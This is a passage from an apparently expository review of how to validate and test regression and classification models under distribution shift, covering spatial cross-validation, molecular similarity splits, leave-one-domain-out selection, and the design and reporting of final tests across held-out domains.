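$$\sum_{i\in c}w_i=m_c\ \text{ for every class }c,\qquad \widehat{\mathrm{MSE}}=\sum_i w_i\,e_i^2.$$

In the example at the start of the section, suppose the buffered tests are spread evenly over the three distance classes. Relative weights of 1.5, 0.9 and 0.6 restore the map's mix and give the correct RMSE of 6.2. No weights could correct the random folds, because they include no tests beyond 50 km. The varying buffers create these long-distance tests from points that have close neighbours.

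Survey statisticians use the same adjustment, called raking, to make a sample match the known age and sex shares of a population. Raking is similar to the density ratio in importance-weighted validation but simpler, because it matches each descriptor separately instead of estimating how common every combination is. This makes the weights more stable but can leave some combinations in the wrong proportions. For example, if a model fails only in mountains far from any station, matching the share of mountains and the share of remote places does not guarantee the right share of remote mountains.

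Brenning and Suesse tested the method on simulated maps with 200 training points and 100 repetitions. The points were placed at random, in ten clusters, or mostly towards one end of an east–west gradient along which the noise variance rose fourfold. The models were a random forest and a form of kriging, a geostatistical method that predicts from a trend and nearby values.

- Random and leave-one-out folds were clearly too optimistic for the clustered and the concentrated samples.
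- Holding out spatial blocks tended to overstate the error, particularly for the random and concentrated samples.
- Distance-matched folds, and weights based on distance alone, removed the optimism for clustered samples but not for concentrated ones, where the tests had the wrong mix of noisy and quiet places.
- Only two methods were nearly unbiased in every design, for both models. These were target weighting and importance weighting, both applied to buffered tests.

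A second simulation, of imaginary species whose distribution depended on environmental variables, gave similar results.

The setting suited target weighting because the descriptors included the gradient that controlled the noise. An analyst with real data has to guess which inputs affect the error. Adding three more descriptors, two of them irrelevant, and using finer classes did not increase the average error of the estimates. But these changes reduced the effective sample size from 58 to 13 percent of the tests for clustered samples and from 40 to 19 percent for concentrated ones.

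### Air pollution in Germany: when ordinary validation may be too pessimistic

Brenning and Suesse also applied their method to nitrogen dioxide, which comes largely from traffic. They mapped its average concentration in 2018 on a 2-km grid covering Germany, using measurements from 503 stations. Half of the stations were in the most densely populated 2 percent of the country. Target weighting and importance weighting gave RMSEs typically 15 to 35 percent lower than other methods did, which suggests that even random cross-validation was too hard a test in this case.

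Their explanation is that pollution varies more in cities. A linear model's residual variance was three times as high in urban areas as in rural ones. A rough calculation shows that this could be enough to explain the gap between the test error and the map's error. If the rural mean squared error is 1 and the urban one is 3, test sets that are half urban have an RMSE of 1.41, and a map that is 2 percent urban has an RMSE of 1.02, 28 percent lower. Longer distances to the nearest station would raise the map's error, but distance seems to have mattered less here than the difference between urban and rural areas.

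The true error is unknown because there are no measurements from a random sample of places in Germany. The weighted estimate is also imprecise, because the 10,000 buffered tests reuse the same 503 stations and the effective sample size after target weighting was only 63. With normally distributed errors, an RMSE from 63 independent rows has a standard error of about 9 percent, versus about 3 percent for 503 rows. A difference of 15 percent is therefore much less certain than one of 35 percent.

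The lower figure estimates the average error per square kilometre. A health researcher estimating people's exposure needs the average error per resident, and most residents live in towns. Weighting the grid cells by population would put far more emphasis on the urban stations and probably give a higher RMSE for the same map.

### Matching the split to new molecules

Chemists face the same problem, with molecular similarity in place of distance on a map. Where assay dates are available, splitting by time is the simplest way to imitate how a model will be used. Robert Sheridan examined this approach in 2013, and according to *Retrospective assessment of rat liver microsomal stability at NCATS*, tests on large datasets from the drug company Merck showed that time splits matched the results of real prospective predictions more closely than random and other splits.

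Many public datasets combine measurements from unrelated laboratories, so even when dates exist, their order may not resemble the progress of a drug project. *Real-World Molecular Out-Of-Distribution* (2023) instead describes the shift by the distance between the training set and the molecules a model is used on, and proposes choosing a split that makes test conditions closer to those of actual use. The shifts it examined reduced predictive performance by up to 60 percent.

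Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Generalization of Drug Target Affinity Prediction Algorithms*, show how much the mix of similarities affects the overall score. They predicted how strongly molecules inhibit a protein, in base-10 log units. They scored each test molecule's similarity to its closest match in the training set from 0 to 1, based on shared structural fragments. For EGFR, a protein involved in several cancers, they split 4,361 molecules at random, and the best of five models had a mean absolute error of 0.60 on the 873 test molecules. Its error was 1.30 on those with a similarity below one third, but there were only 16 of them, so they barely affected the average.

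They then built a balanced test set with about equal numbers of molecules at low, medium and high similarity. The table gives results for the same kind of model on BACE1, an enzyme that researchers have targeted in Alzheimer's disease.

| Similarity to training set | Random split: molecules | Random split: error | Balanced split: molecules | Balanced split: error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1/3 | 10 | 1.12 | 309 | 1.03 |
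| 1/3 to 2/3 | 67 | 0.69 | 311 | 0.67 |
| Above 2/3 | 851 | 0.46 | 308 | 0.48 |
| All | 928 | 0.48 | 928 | 0.73 |

The error at each level of similarity hardly changed, yet the overall error rose by half. The first overall figure applies to a chemist who mostly makes close variants of known molecules, and the second to one whose new molecules are spread evenly over the three levels. The errors within each level are not always this stable. For another enzyme, the error on low-similarity molecules was 0.66 in a random test set, which had eight of them, and 1.06 in a balanced test set, which had 244.

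A chemist who already has a list of molecules to screen can match the split to them. If $e_k$ is the number of test molecules wanted at similarity level $k$ and $o_k$ is the number a given split provides, the aim is to minimise

$$\sum_k\frac{(o_k-e_k)^2}{e_k}.$$

Trying every possible split would take far too long, so Zhang, Hu and colleagues let each molecule belong partly to the training set and partly to the test set. They adjust these shares step by step to lower the sum, and add a penalty that pushes each molecule entirely into one set or the other.

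They tried this on EGFR, using the 70 percent of molecules that came from one database for training and validation and the remaining 30 percent as an external test. They split the 70 percent to imitate its similarity to the external molecules, then used the split to tune five models. For all five, this split led to better results on the external molecules than random splits, scaffold splits or a method that simulates time splits. Its validation scores were also the closest to the external scores. Matching the split required the external molecules' structures but not their measured activity. The test covers only one protein and one external set, so the evidence is encouraging but not strong.

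All these methods depend on how the analyst measures distance. In *Beyond Scaffold Splits*, Zheng, Guo and colleagues (2026) ranked molecules by novelty in four ways, three based on structural fragments and one on physical and chemical properties. The ranking from one standard set of fragments had an average correlation of only 0.20 with the ranking from properties. A split that matches the new molecules on one measure may therefore be far too easy or too hard on another.

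### Forecasts and stress tests

A forecast estimates the error in a particular use, so its test rows should be as varied and as difficult as the rows in that use. A stress test uses harder rows to find out where a model fails. Much of the dispute over forest maps came from confusing the two. Ploton and colleagues' buffer experiment is an informative stress test because it shows that their model had learned almost nothing that would carry over to places 100 km away. But as a forecast, it would greatly overestimate the average error over a well-sampled map.

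Zheng and colleagues designed a stress test for models of how drugs behave in the body. They grouped molecules by scaffold and scored each group by how far its properties were from those of the typical group and its ten nearest neighbours. The highest-scoring groups, about 20 percent of the molecules, became the test set. For comparison, they also divided the same groups in the same proportions by ordinary scaffold splitting, so the two tests differed only in which groups they held out.

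Two of their six tasks were regression. The table gives the mean absolute error under each split, including those from two published methods, Lo-Hi and DataSAIL, that also aim to keep similar molecules apart. A dash means the method produced no usable split or they got no result in the available computing time.

| Outcome | Scaffold split | Most remote groups | Lo-Hi | DataSAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
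| Solubility in water (log units) | 1.37 | 1.92 | 1.54 | – |
| Binding to blood plasma proteins (percentage points) | 11.2 | 17.9 | – | 10.4 |

Holding out the most remote groups raised the error by 39 percent for solubility and 59 percent for protein binding. DataSAIL's split, though designed to be demanding, was slightly easier than the scaffold split for protein binding. No split was the hardest on all six tasks, so a model that passes one stress test may still fail another. Zheng and colleagues describe their test as a stress test, not a simulation of a real drug project. They write that turning it into a forecast would require measurements on newly made compounds.

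A stress test can still help forecast error if it reports the error at each level of difficulty. Suppose a chemist working on BACE1 expects 60 percent of the next batch of molecules to have low similarity to the training set, 30 percent medium and 10 percent high. The errors from the balanced split then give a forecast of $0.6\times1.03+0.3\times0.67+0.1\times0.48=0.87$ log units, compared with 0.48 from the random split. This assumes that the new molecules in each class are about as hard to predict as the tested ones. The assumption is weakest for the low-similarity class, which has no lower limit and could include molecules far less similar to the training set than any in the test set.

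## Does validating on held-out domains choose better models for new ones?

Validating on held-out domains sometimes chooses better models for new ones. In a regression benchmark on ship and weather data, settings chosen on held-out domains usually gave lower errors on new domains than settings chosen by in-distribution validation. In image classification, holding out domains has not reliably helped and has sometimes led to worse choices.

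The usual method is leave-one-domain-out validation. An analyst who has data from five hospitals and wants to choose among twenty settings of a model would:

1. fit the model with the first setting to four hospitals and measure its squared error on the fifth;
2. repeat this with each of the other hospitals held out, and average the five errors;
3. do the same for every setting and keep the one with the lowest average;
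4. refit the model with that setting to all five hospitals.

The alternative is pooled source validation, a form of in-distribution validation. The analyst holds out some rows from every hospital, pools them and picks the setting with the lowest error on the pool. This needs 20 fits before the final one, compared with 100 for leave-one-domain-out.

### Domains as draws from a population

The argument for holding out domains treats them as random draws from a population, just as ordinary cross-validation treats rows. *Domain Generalization by Marginal Transfer Learning* (Blanchard, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2017) develops this framework, which goes back to work by Baxter in 1997. In one example, sorting blood cells by type, each patient is a domain and each cell is a row. Cells look somewhat different in every patient, but some tendencies hold for all patients, so data from earlier patients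 help to sort the next patient's cells.

Suppose that $N$ source domains and one new domain are independent draws from the same population. Let $R_N$ be the expected squared error on the new domain of a model trained on the $N$ source domains. If $\hat f_{-d}$ is the model trained without domain $d$, and $\mathrm{MSE}_d$ is the mean squared error on that domain, then

$$\mathrm{LODO}=\frac1N\sum_{d=1}^{N}\mathrm{MSE}_d\big(\hat f_{-d}\big),\qquad \mathbb E[\mathrm{LODO}]=R_{N-1}.$$

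The second equation holds because $\hat f_{-d}$ was trained without domain $d$, which is an independent draw from the same population. The model's expected error on domain $d$ is therefore the same as on a new domain. Each term in the sum has expected value $R_{N-1}$, and so does their average.

This argument requires the new hospital to come from the same population of hospitals as the old ones. Unlike importance weighting, it does not require overlap, or that the relation between inputs and outcome stay the same from one hospital to the next.

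*Empirical investigation of multi-source cross-validation in clinical ECG classification* (Leinonen, Wong and colleagues, 2024) tests leave-one-domain-out estimates on 103,438 heart recordings from five sources, and credits Geras and Sutton with proving that such estimates are unbiased. For four kinds of classifier, random k-fold cross-validation overestimated performance on a new source. Leave-one-domain-out estimates had almost no bias but varied more.

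That extra variation matters when the analyst chooses a model. Suppose model B's mean squared error averages 0.5 lower than model A's on new domains, but the difference varies between domains with a standard deviation of 2. With four source domains, the average difference has a standard error of about 1, so the analyst would pick the wrong model about 31 percent of the time. With 16 domains, this falls to 16 percent. More rows from the same four domains would hardly help. Similarly, one term in the bound that Blanchard and colleagues prove for their own method shrinks only as $1/\sqrt N$, where $N$ is the number of domains, however many rows each domain has.

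Pooled validation compares models on many rows from familiar domains, so its scores are less noisy than those from leave-one-domain-out validation, but they estimate error on familiar domains rather than new ones. It will still pick the right model if the models rank the same way on both, as they often do. Leave-one-domain-out validation therefore chooses better models only if it corrects enough wrong rankings to make up for its extra noise.

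Leave-one-domain-out validation trains each validation model on one fewer domain than the final model, so with only a few source domains it may select a setting that is not the best for the final model.

### When the new domain is not such a draw

If the new domain comes from outside the population, the leave-one-domain-out score can be wrong by any amount. This can easily happen when domains have a natural order. Suppose a shipowner has data from light, moderate and fresh winds and wants predictions for gales. Holding out moderate winds tests interpolation, and holding out light winds tests extrapolation toward calmer conditions. The fold that holds out fresh winds is the one that resembles the intended use, and it counts for only a third of the score.

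Hospitals can differ just as much. In *Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts*, Bertsimas, Gao and colleagues (2026) predicted the risk that cancer would return within five years of liver surgery. They measured calibration error, the average gap between predicted and observed risk. For models trained on surgery-only patients at Johns Hopkins Hospital in Baltimore, this error was below 0.10 in Rotterdam and Yokohama but nearly 0.35 in Graz. The share of patients alive without recurrence after five years was 22 percent in Baltimore, 25 in Rotterdam, 24 in Yokohama and 62 in Graz. An analyst who had validated only in Rotterdam and Yokohama would have concluded that the models worked well elsewhere.

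Bertsimas and colleagues suggest looking for similar domains instead of averaging over all of them. At each of the five hospitals with surgery-only patients, the model from the hospital with the most similar recurrence rate was the best or second-best calibrated of the outside models. This rule requires knowing the new hospital's overall recurrence rate, but not which patients relapsed.

### DomainBed: three ways of choosing a model

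Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, introduced DomainBed, a set of tests for methods meant to work on new domains. It initially covered seven image-classification datasets and nine training algorithms. They held out one domain at a time, trained each algorithm on the others with 20 random hyperparameter settings, and chose among the settings in three ways. They repeated the study three times, training 45,900 networks.

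The table shows the average percentage accuracy on the hidden domains for plain training. This method minimises the average error over all source rows. The last column shows the average across the six datasets other than Colored MNIST.

| Selection method | What it assumes | All seven datasets | Colored MNIST | Other six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled source validation | The new domain resembles the sources | 67.0 | 52.0 | 69.5 |
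| Leave-one-domain-out | All domains come from one population | 63.8 | 34.2 | 68.7 |
| Oracle selection | Labels from the new domain are available | 68.9 | 58.5 | 70.7 |

Pooled validation beat leave-one-domain-out on average for all nine algorithms. For plain training, about four fifths of the difference came from Colored MNIST, an artificial dataset of handwritten digits in which colour predicts the label differently in each domain. It has only three domains, so holding out one for testing and another for validation leaves just one for training, and a model cannot learn from one domain that colour is unreliable. On the other six datasets, the difference was only 0.8 percentage points.

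The selection method also changed how the algorithms compared. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) looks for features on which the same final classifier works best in every domain. With pooled validation, its average accuracy was 1.0 point below that of plain training, but with oracle selection it was 0.3 points above. Most of IRM's improvement came from Colored MNIST, where its accuracy rose from 51.8 to 70.2 percent. A researcher who tuned IRM on the test domain and plain training on the source domains would have credited IRM with a 2.2-point gain, most of it due to the difference in tuning.

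Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that anyone proposing an algorithm for new domains should also say how to choose its settings, because that choice also depends on assumptions about the new domain. They do not conclude that pooled validation is the right way to choose, and the oracle's lead suggests that a better method could improve on it.

### Wild-Tab: held-out winds and climates

In *Wild-Tab*, Kolesnikov (2023) applied similar tests to regression. Two of the three datasets contain readings taken every minute over four years, one from a real cargo ship and one from a simulation. The task for both is to predict the ship's power use from ten inputs. The third dataset has more than four million rows, and the task is to predict air temperature around the world from 123 weather variables.

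Kolesnikov first split each dataset by time into training, validation and test periods. He then divided the validation and test periods into rows from domains seen in training and rows from domains absent from the training data. A domain is a range of wind speeds in the ship data and a type of climate in the temperature data.

This gives two validation sets, and Kolesnikov chose settings with each in turn. The table shows the mean absolute error of plain training under both choices, in kilowatts for the ships and degrees Celsius for temperature.

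| Dataset | Settings chosen on | Validation, familiar | Validation, new | Test, familiar | Test, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real ship | Familiar domains | 624 | 901 | 619 | 2,253 |
| Real ship | New domains | 1,002 | 628 | 996 | 1,576 |
| Simulated ship | Familiar domains | 797 | 751 | 798 | 1,022 |
| Simulated ship | New domains | 872 | 705 | 875 | 932 |
| Temperature | Familiar domains | 1.30 | 1.67 | 1.29 | 1.80 |
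| Temperature | New domains | 1.36 | 1.60 | 1.35 | 1.74 |

For the real ship, validation on held-out winds greatly understated the error on the new winds in the test set. With settings chosen on new winds, the error was 628 kW on the new-wind validation set and 1,576 kW on the new-wind test set, 2.5 times as high. During validation, the error was even lower in new winds than in familiar ones. The passage of time alone does not explain the increase, because the error in familiar winds was 1,002 kW in the validation period and 996 kW in the later test period.

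Yet choosing settings on held-out winds instead of familiar ones lowered the prediction error for the real ship in new test winds by 30 percent, from 2,253 to 1,576 kW. The reductions were 9 percent for the simulated ship and 3 percent for temperature. Kolesnikov also tried nine training methods designed for new domains. Across these methods and plain training, choosing settings on held-out domains gave a lower error on new test domains in 26 of 30 combinations of method and dataset. The 30 results are not independent, since they come from only three splits.

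For the real ship, the better settings raised the error in familiar winds by 61 percent. For a ship that mostly sails in familiar winds, the settings from in-distribution validation would be the better choice.

The held-out winds were much less useful for choosing between kinds of model. Kolesnikov tried three more elaborate networks on the real ship, again with plain training and settings chosen on new winds. Their validation errors in new winds were 568 to 582 kW, lower than the simple network's 628. Their test errors in new winds were 1,883 to 2,215 kW, higher than the simple network's 1,576. Picking the network with the lowest validation error would have raised the test error by 40 percent. The ten training methods for the simple network were also hard to tell apart by validation error. Their validation errors in new winds ranged only from 610 to 673 kW and had a rank correlation of about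 0.2 with their test errors.

Comparisons between gradient-boosted trees and the simple network, with the network's settings chosen on familiar domains, gave mixed results. On the real ship, validation in new winds correctly favoured the trees, which had a test error of 1,719 kW compared with the network's 2,253 kW. On the other two datasets, new-domain validation narrowly favoured the trees, but the network did better on the test. In-distribution validation favoured the network on all three datasets, which was the correct choice on all but the real ship.

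One possible explanation is that the search included settings that fitted familiar winds closely but failed badly on others. Validating on almost any unfamiliar wind would expose such settings. Ranking several reasonable models is harder and probably requires validation winds that resemble the test winds.

### A selection rule fixed before the test

Researchers can also overfit a selection rule if they try many ways of combining validation scores and report the one that works best on their test domains. That rule may fail on other domains. To guard against this, Zaveri (2026), in *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer*, developed a rule on two image-classification datasets and finalized it before using two others.

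On the first two datasets, VLCS and Office-Home, Zaveri measured the accuracy of 64 settings on each of eight target domains. Source scores ranked the settings quite well, and their average rank correlation with target accuracy was 0.87 for pooled validation and 0.82 for leave-one-domain-out. But the setting with the highest pooled validation score was 0.94 percentage points less accurate on the target domain than the best of the 64. The gap was 2.06 points for leave-one-domain-out.

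Zaveri therefore combined the two scores:

1. Keep the 16 settings with the highest pooled validation accuracy.
2. For each of these, calculate the accuracy on every source domain when that domain is left out of training.
3. Choose the setting with the highest average accuracy minus the standard deviation across domains.

The third step favours settings that do well on all the source domains over settings that do very well on some and badly on others.

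The two new datasets were TerraIncognita, with photographs of wild animals from four camera locations, and SVIRO, with images of ten car interiors. Each location or car served once as the target. The table shows how much the rule changed accuracy relative to pooled validation, averaged over five training runs for each target.

| Dataset | Change (percentage points) | Targets where the rule did better | Targets where it did worse |
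|---|---|---|---|
| TerraIncognita | +0.44 | 2 | 2 |
| SVIRO | −0.25 | 3 | 7 |
| Both, weighted equally | +0.10 | 5 | 9 |

Zaveri found no reliable gain. The 95 percent interval for the combined change runs from −0.69 to 0.96 points, which allows for a modest benefit or loss, so the study does not establish that the two methods are equivalent. Effects on single targets ranged from a gain of 2.7 points at one camera location to a loss of 4.3 points in one car.

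In all 14 tasks, the rule picked a setting that scored better on the source domains in the third step than pooled validation's choice, but only five of those settings were more accurate on the target. Training noise made small gains hard to detect. When Zaveri retrained the same setting from different random starts, the standard deviation of target accuracy was typically 2.3 points on TerraIncognita and 1.2 on SVIRO.

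An earlier experiment in the same study used a different rule, averaging the mean and the worst of the held-out accuracies. On product reviews, the rule lowered accuracy by 0.34 points relative to pooled validation (95 percent interval 0.05 to 0.65). On a set of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, the result was inconclusive. In this experiment, leave-one-domain-out also needed three times as many fits for the same number of settings, so pooled validation could have tried more settings in the same computing time.

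All of these tests are on classification, and the second group used one pretrained image network with short training runs. They are good evidence against assuming that validating on held-out domains leads to better model choices, but they provide little evidence about regression models that have to extrapolate. For those models, a poor setting can multiply the error, as it did for the real ship.

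### Evidence from hospitals

Medical data show more clearly when a held-out domain helps. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (Zhang, Dullerud et al., 2021) compares two ways of choosing model settings: validating on one domain set aside only for that purpose, and pooled validation on the training domains. The models predicted deaths in intensive care or diagnosed disease from chest X-rays, and were scored by AUC.

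On the original data, validating on a held-out domain did not help. For deaths, plain training gave an AUC on new patients of 0.879 with pooled validation and 0.871 with held-out-domain validation. For pneumonia, the AUCs were 0.718 and 0.697, respectively. The test region probably did not differ much from the others for deaths, since models trained on other regions did as well there as a model trained on the region itself.

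They then added a misleading input to the intensive-care data. It was a copy of the outcome that was wrong for 50 percent of patients in the validation domain and 90 percent in the test domain, while its average error rate across the training domains varied.

| Average share wrong in training | AUC, pooled validation | AUC, held-out domain |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.305 | 0.678 |
| 30% | 0.694 | 0.697 |
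| 50% | 0.865 | 0.865 |

When the input usually gave the right answer in training, pooled validation favoured models that relied on it, and these did worse than guessing on the test domain. The input was useless in the held-out validation domain, so models that relied on it scored badly there. The held-out domain helped because Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues had built it to differ from the training domains in the same direction as the test domain, but by less. An analyst can sometimes find such a domain, for example by validating on the windiest months before predicting for gales, but only by knowing how the new domain will differ.

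Regression results from intensive care show what happens when the new hospital differs more than the source hospitals differ from each other. Londschien, Burger and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression*, used nine databases covering 400,000 patients in North America, Europe and China. One task was to predict creatinine, a measure of kidney function, 24 hours ahead on a logarithmic scale. Their method, anchor regression, minimises

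$$\sum_{d}\Big[\sum_{i\in d}e_i^2+(\gamma-1)\,n_d\,\bar e_d^{\,2}\Big],$$

where $e_i$ is the error on row $i$, $n_d$ is the number of rows in database $d$, and $\bar e_d$ is the average error there. With $\gamma=1$, this is ordinary least squares. A larger $\gamma$ adds a penalty for predictions that are too high on average in some databases and too low in others.

In theory, $\gamma$ should match the size of the coming shift relative to the differences among the training databases. Pooled validation would tend to select $\gamma=1$, since ordinary least squares already minimizes pooled squared error in training. Leave-one-domain-out validation can select a larger value, but its choice is based only on differences among the training databases. It typically selected a $\gamma$ between 1 and 4. Londschien and colleagues consider these values reasonable for the six fairly similar databases but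 too small for three dissimilar ones, which came from a Chinese children's hospital, Chinese patients with infections and a group of Chicago hospitals with sparser records.

They considered choosing $\gamma$ by the error on the worst held-out database instead of the average error. But creatinine is harder to predict in some databases than in others, so the database with the largest error may just be the noisiest. In the linear version, $\gamma$ is also hard to set from prior knowledge, because its best value depends on the model's ordinary penalty. When they made that penalty ten times larger, the best $\gamma$ became about ten times smaller.

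The choice of $\gamma$ had a modest effect. With boosted trees, a well-chosen value lowered the mean squared error by about 3 percent at the children's hospital and about 1 percent at several others. A small amount of local data helped more. A model trained on fewer than 100 patients from the children's hospital predicted creatinine there as well as the models trained on all six other databases.

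## How should the final test set be built and its result reported?

A final test needs whole domains that had no influence on the model or its settings. This rules out any domain used to choose the settings, even if the model never trained on it. Kolesnikov's real-ship model had an error of 628 kW in the new winds used for validation and 1,576 kW in the new winds kept for the test.

### Designing the test, step by step

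Designing the test set starts with a written statement of the model's intended use. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) treats the conditions of use as part of the performance claim, not as a qualification added afterwards. In automated driving, for example, developers specify the places, weather, roads and traffic in which a system will operate. A test under those conditions supports a claim about them, and any wider claim needs more evidence. For a regression model, the statement might be "predict creatinine 24 hours ahead for adults in hospitals that supplied no training data". This statement makes each hospital a domain and excludes children from the claim.

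Suppose an analyst has data from 20 such hospitals. The rest of the design could go like this:

1. Reserve five hospitals for the final test before fitting anything.
2. In the other fifteen, set aside a fifth of the patients, with all their rows, as an in-distribution test set.
3. Choose the model and its settings using only the remaining patients, for example by leaving out one of the fifteen hospitals at a time.
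4. Refit the chosen model to all of those remaining patients. Write down the model, the baseline and the error measure.
5. Compute the errors on both test sets, once.

If future hospitals will resemble the present ones, the analyst can draw the five at random. If they will differ in a known direction, such as later years, the test domains should lie further in that direction. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of ten datasets with real-world shifts, includes a set of satellite images split by year, with training images from before 2013, validation images from 2013 to 2015 and test images from 2016 onwards. Meyer and colleagues likewise advise selecting the test data by the same rules as the validation folds.

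Setting aside five hospitals for testing leaves little to train on when there are only six or seven. Linnenbrink and colleagues prefer a separate test set, because using the same cross-validation to choose a model and to report its error leaks information, but they accept that small datasets may force a compromise. Nested validation is one way to avoid the leak without a separate test set. The analyst holds out each domain in turn as the test and repeats the tuning on the others. With five domains and 20 settings, each of the five rounds takes 80 fits to tune and one to refit, or 405 fits in total. The result describes the procedure rather than one finished model, because a different fitted model predicts each test domain.

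### Measuring the gap

The in-distribution test set provides a baseline for measuring how much the error grows in new domains. *Improving External Prediction in New Clusters with Mixed-Effects Models* (2026) makes this comparison well by measuring both errors with the same fitted models. Ten-fold cross-validation on 813 hospital stays gave the error for familiar hospitals, and each of the ten fitted models also predicted all 626 stays in 20 other hospitals. One of the two methods adjusted its predictions for each familiar hospital but had to predict without that adjustment in the new ones, as it would in use.

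A gap of this kind can still mislead, because the new domains may simply be harder. In the wheat images in *WILDS*, some regions grow wheat more densely, which makes the heads harder to detect for any model. The remedy is to train a second model on a mixture that includes some data from the test domains, keeping the training set about the same size, and to score it on other rows from those domains. For wheat, this raised accuracy from 49.6 to 63.3 percent, so the shift accounted for a good part of the errors. For a regression task, predicting household wealth from satellite images in new countries, the correlation between predictions and outcomes rose from 0.45 to 0.60. (These datasets were candidates for the collection only if the drop was large, so they don't show how big a typical gap is.)

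Suppose a model's mean squared error is 16 in familiar hospitals and 36 in new ones, while a model trained partly on the new hospitals' patients has an error of 30 there. The lack of local training data accounts for 6 of the 20-point gap between familiar and new hospitals, and the other 14 would remain even with that data.

### Repeated looks at the test domains

Suppose the error in the five reserved hospitals is disappointing, so the analyst changes the model, tests it again and keeps the change if the error falls. After a few rounds, the analyst is using the test hospitals as a validation set, which is close to the oracle selection in DomainBed.

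Chance alone can make the best-scoring model look better than it is. If twenty models all have a true mean squared error of 10, and their test errors, averaged over the test domains, vary independently with a standard deviation of 1, the lowest test error will be about 8.1 on average.

*Quantitative Overfitting Management for Human-in-the-loop ML Application Development with ease.ml/meter* (2019) sets out how many test rows it takes to guard against this. For $T$ models fixed in advance, and errors that lie between 0 and 1, all $T$ estimates will be within $\varepsilon$ of the truth with probability $1-\delta$ if the number of independent test rows is at least

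$$\frac{\ln(2T/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}.$$

For twenty models, $\varepsilon=0.05$ and $\delta=0.05$, that is 1,337 rows, which is not enough if each model depends on the previous result. The simplest safe method then is to use a fresh test set for each model, or about 26,700 rows in total. These bounds are cautious, but if the claim concerns new domains, each domain counts as a single row. Even the smaller bound would then require 1,337 domains, which is impractical when the domains are hospitals.

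Other remedies limit what the analyst learns from each use of the test set. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) gives an algorithm for reusing a test set many times without overfitting to it. The algorithm works partly by releasing only a noisy version of each result, according to *The Generic Holdout* (2018), which gives a stricter method that reveals only whether a hypothesis passed.

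There is evidence that reusing a test set is less dangerous in practice than in theory. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) describes how researchers built new test sets for the image benchmarks ImageNet and CIFAR-10 after years of heavy reuse. Accuracy generally fell on the new sets, but there was little or no sign of overfitting from the reuse, and the models that did better on the old sets also did better on the new ones. This is reassuring for benchmarks with thousands of test images, but much less so for a test set of five hospitals, where a chance improvement at one hospital can move the average.

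The easiest protection is to fix the selection rule before using the confirmation datasets, as Zaveri did. If a test result leads to a change in the model, researchers should treat those domains as validation data from then on and wait for new ones to test on. The report should also state how many times anyone looked at the test results.

### Why more rows don't make up for few domains

Suppose the mean squared errors in five test domains are 1, 1, 2, 2 and 9. Their average is 3 and their standard deviation is 3.4, so the standard error of the average is $3.4/\sqrt5=1.5$. In general, with $D$ domains of $m$ independent rows each, the squared standard error is about

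$$\frac{1}{D}\left(\tau^2+\frac{v}{m}\right),$$

where $\tau^2$ is the variance of the true errors between domains and $v$ is the variance of the squared errors within a domain. More rows shrink only the second term. If the five figures already come from millions of rows, the standard error is still 1.5. Twenty domains with the same spread would halve it.

The usual 95 percent interval for the average runs from −1.2 to 7.2, although the quantity cannot be negative. With only five domains, and the fifth so far from the rest that leaving it out would halve the average, it is better to report all five figures.

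Repeating the training with new random seeds does not help with this either. For each of 14 target domains, Zaveri trained a model with the selected setting five times on the source domains and tested it on the target, but counted the 70 results as 14 observations. Lawal and colleagues likewise note that their five seeds on seven datasets show that a result is consistent on those datasets, but not that it would hold on others.

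The difference between two models' errors can be much more certain than either error. If a baseline has mean squared errors of 2, 2, 3, 3 and 10 in the same five domains, the model's error is lower by 1 in each. The difficulty of the fifth domain cancels in the difference, as noise did in Wager's comparison.

A different question is how bad the next domain might be. Suppose one fixed model has been through $D$ test domains, and that these and the next one are exchangeable, meaning that any order of them was equally likely. Each of the $D+1$ domains is then equally likely to have the largest error, so the chance that the next is worse than all those tested is at most

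$$\frac{1}{D+1}.$$

For five domains this is 17 percent. To bring it down to 5 percent, the analyst needs 19.

In *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models*, Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues (2022) prove a more general result that also covers models trained on different subsets of the domains and a next domain from a somewhat different population. If every kind of domain is at most $\Gamma$ times as common or as rare in the new population as in the old, the chance is at most $\Gamma^2/(D+\Gamma^2)$. With five domains, this bound rises from 17 percent at $\Gamma=1$ to 44 percent at $\Gamma=2$.

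They applied their method to predictions of how much certain money a person would accept in place of a gamble, using data from 44 groups of subjects. Within a group, flexible methods such as random forests were slightly more accurate than standard economic models for most groups. Across groups, the order changed. They divided each error by the lowest error that any method in a chosen set could reach when fitted to the new group itself. For cumulative prospect theory, an economic model of how people weigh gains, losses and probabilities, the 5th and 95th percentiles of this ratio were 1.02 and 2.62. For the random forest they were 1.02 and 6.42. (Each pair forms an interval with a guaranteed coverage of 81 percent for a new group.)

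When Andrews and colleagues kept only groups that had faced the same gambles, the intervals were nearly identical. The forest seems to have had trouble mainly because the inputs (the gambles on offer) changed, rather than because people differed.

Their data also show that it is not always obvious what to count as a domain, since 30 of the 44 groups came from a single paper. If groups are treated as exchangeable, the result applies to a new group, which may well come from a paper already in the data. For the result to apply to a new paper, each paper has to count as one domain, which leaves only 14. Andrews and colleagues repeated the analysis with papers as domains and got similar results.

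### Pooled, averaged or worst-domain RMSE?

Suppose the five domains, with errors of 1, 1, 2, 2 and 9, contribute 400, 300, 200, 80 and 20 rows respectively. The overall RMSE then depends on how the domains are weighted.

| Measure | RMSE | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled over rows | 1.20 | How large is the error on a typical row, if future rows come from these domains in these proportions? |
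| Averaged over domains, then square root | 1.73 | How large is the error in a new domain, on average? |
| Worst domain | 3.00 | How bad has it been anywhere so far? |

The study that tested its models on 20 new hospitals used the second measure, which gives each hospital equal weight. The first measure would suit a company that serves the same five sites in steady proportions.

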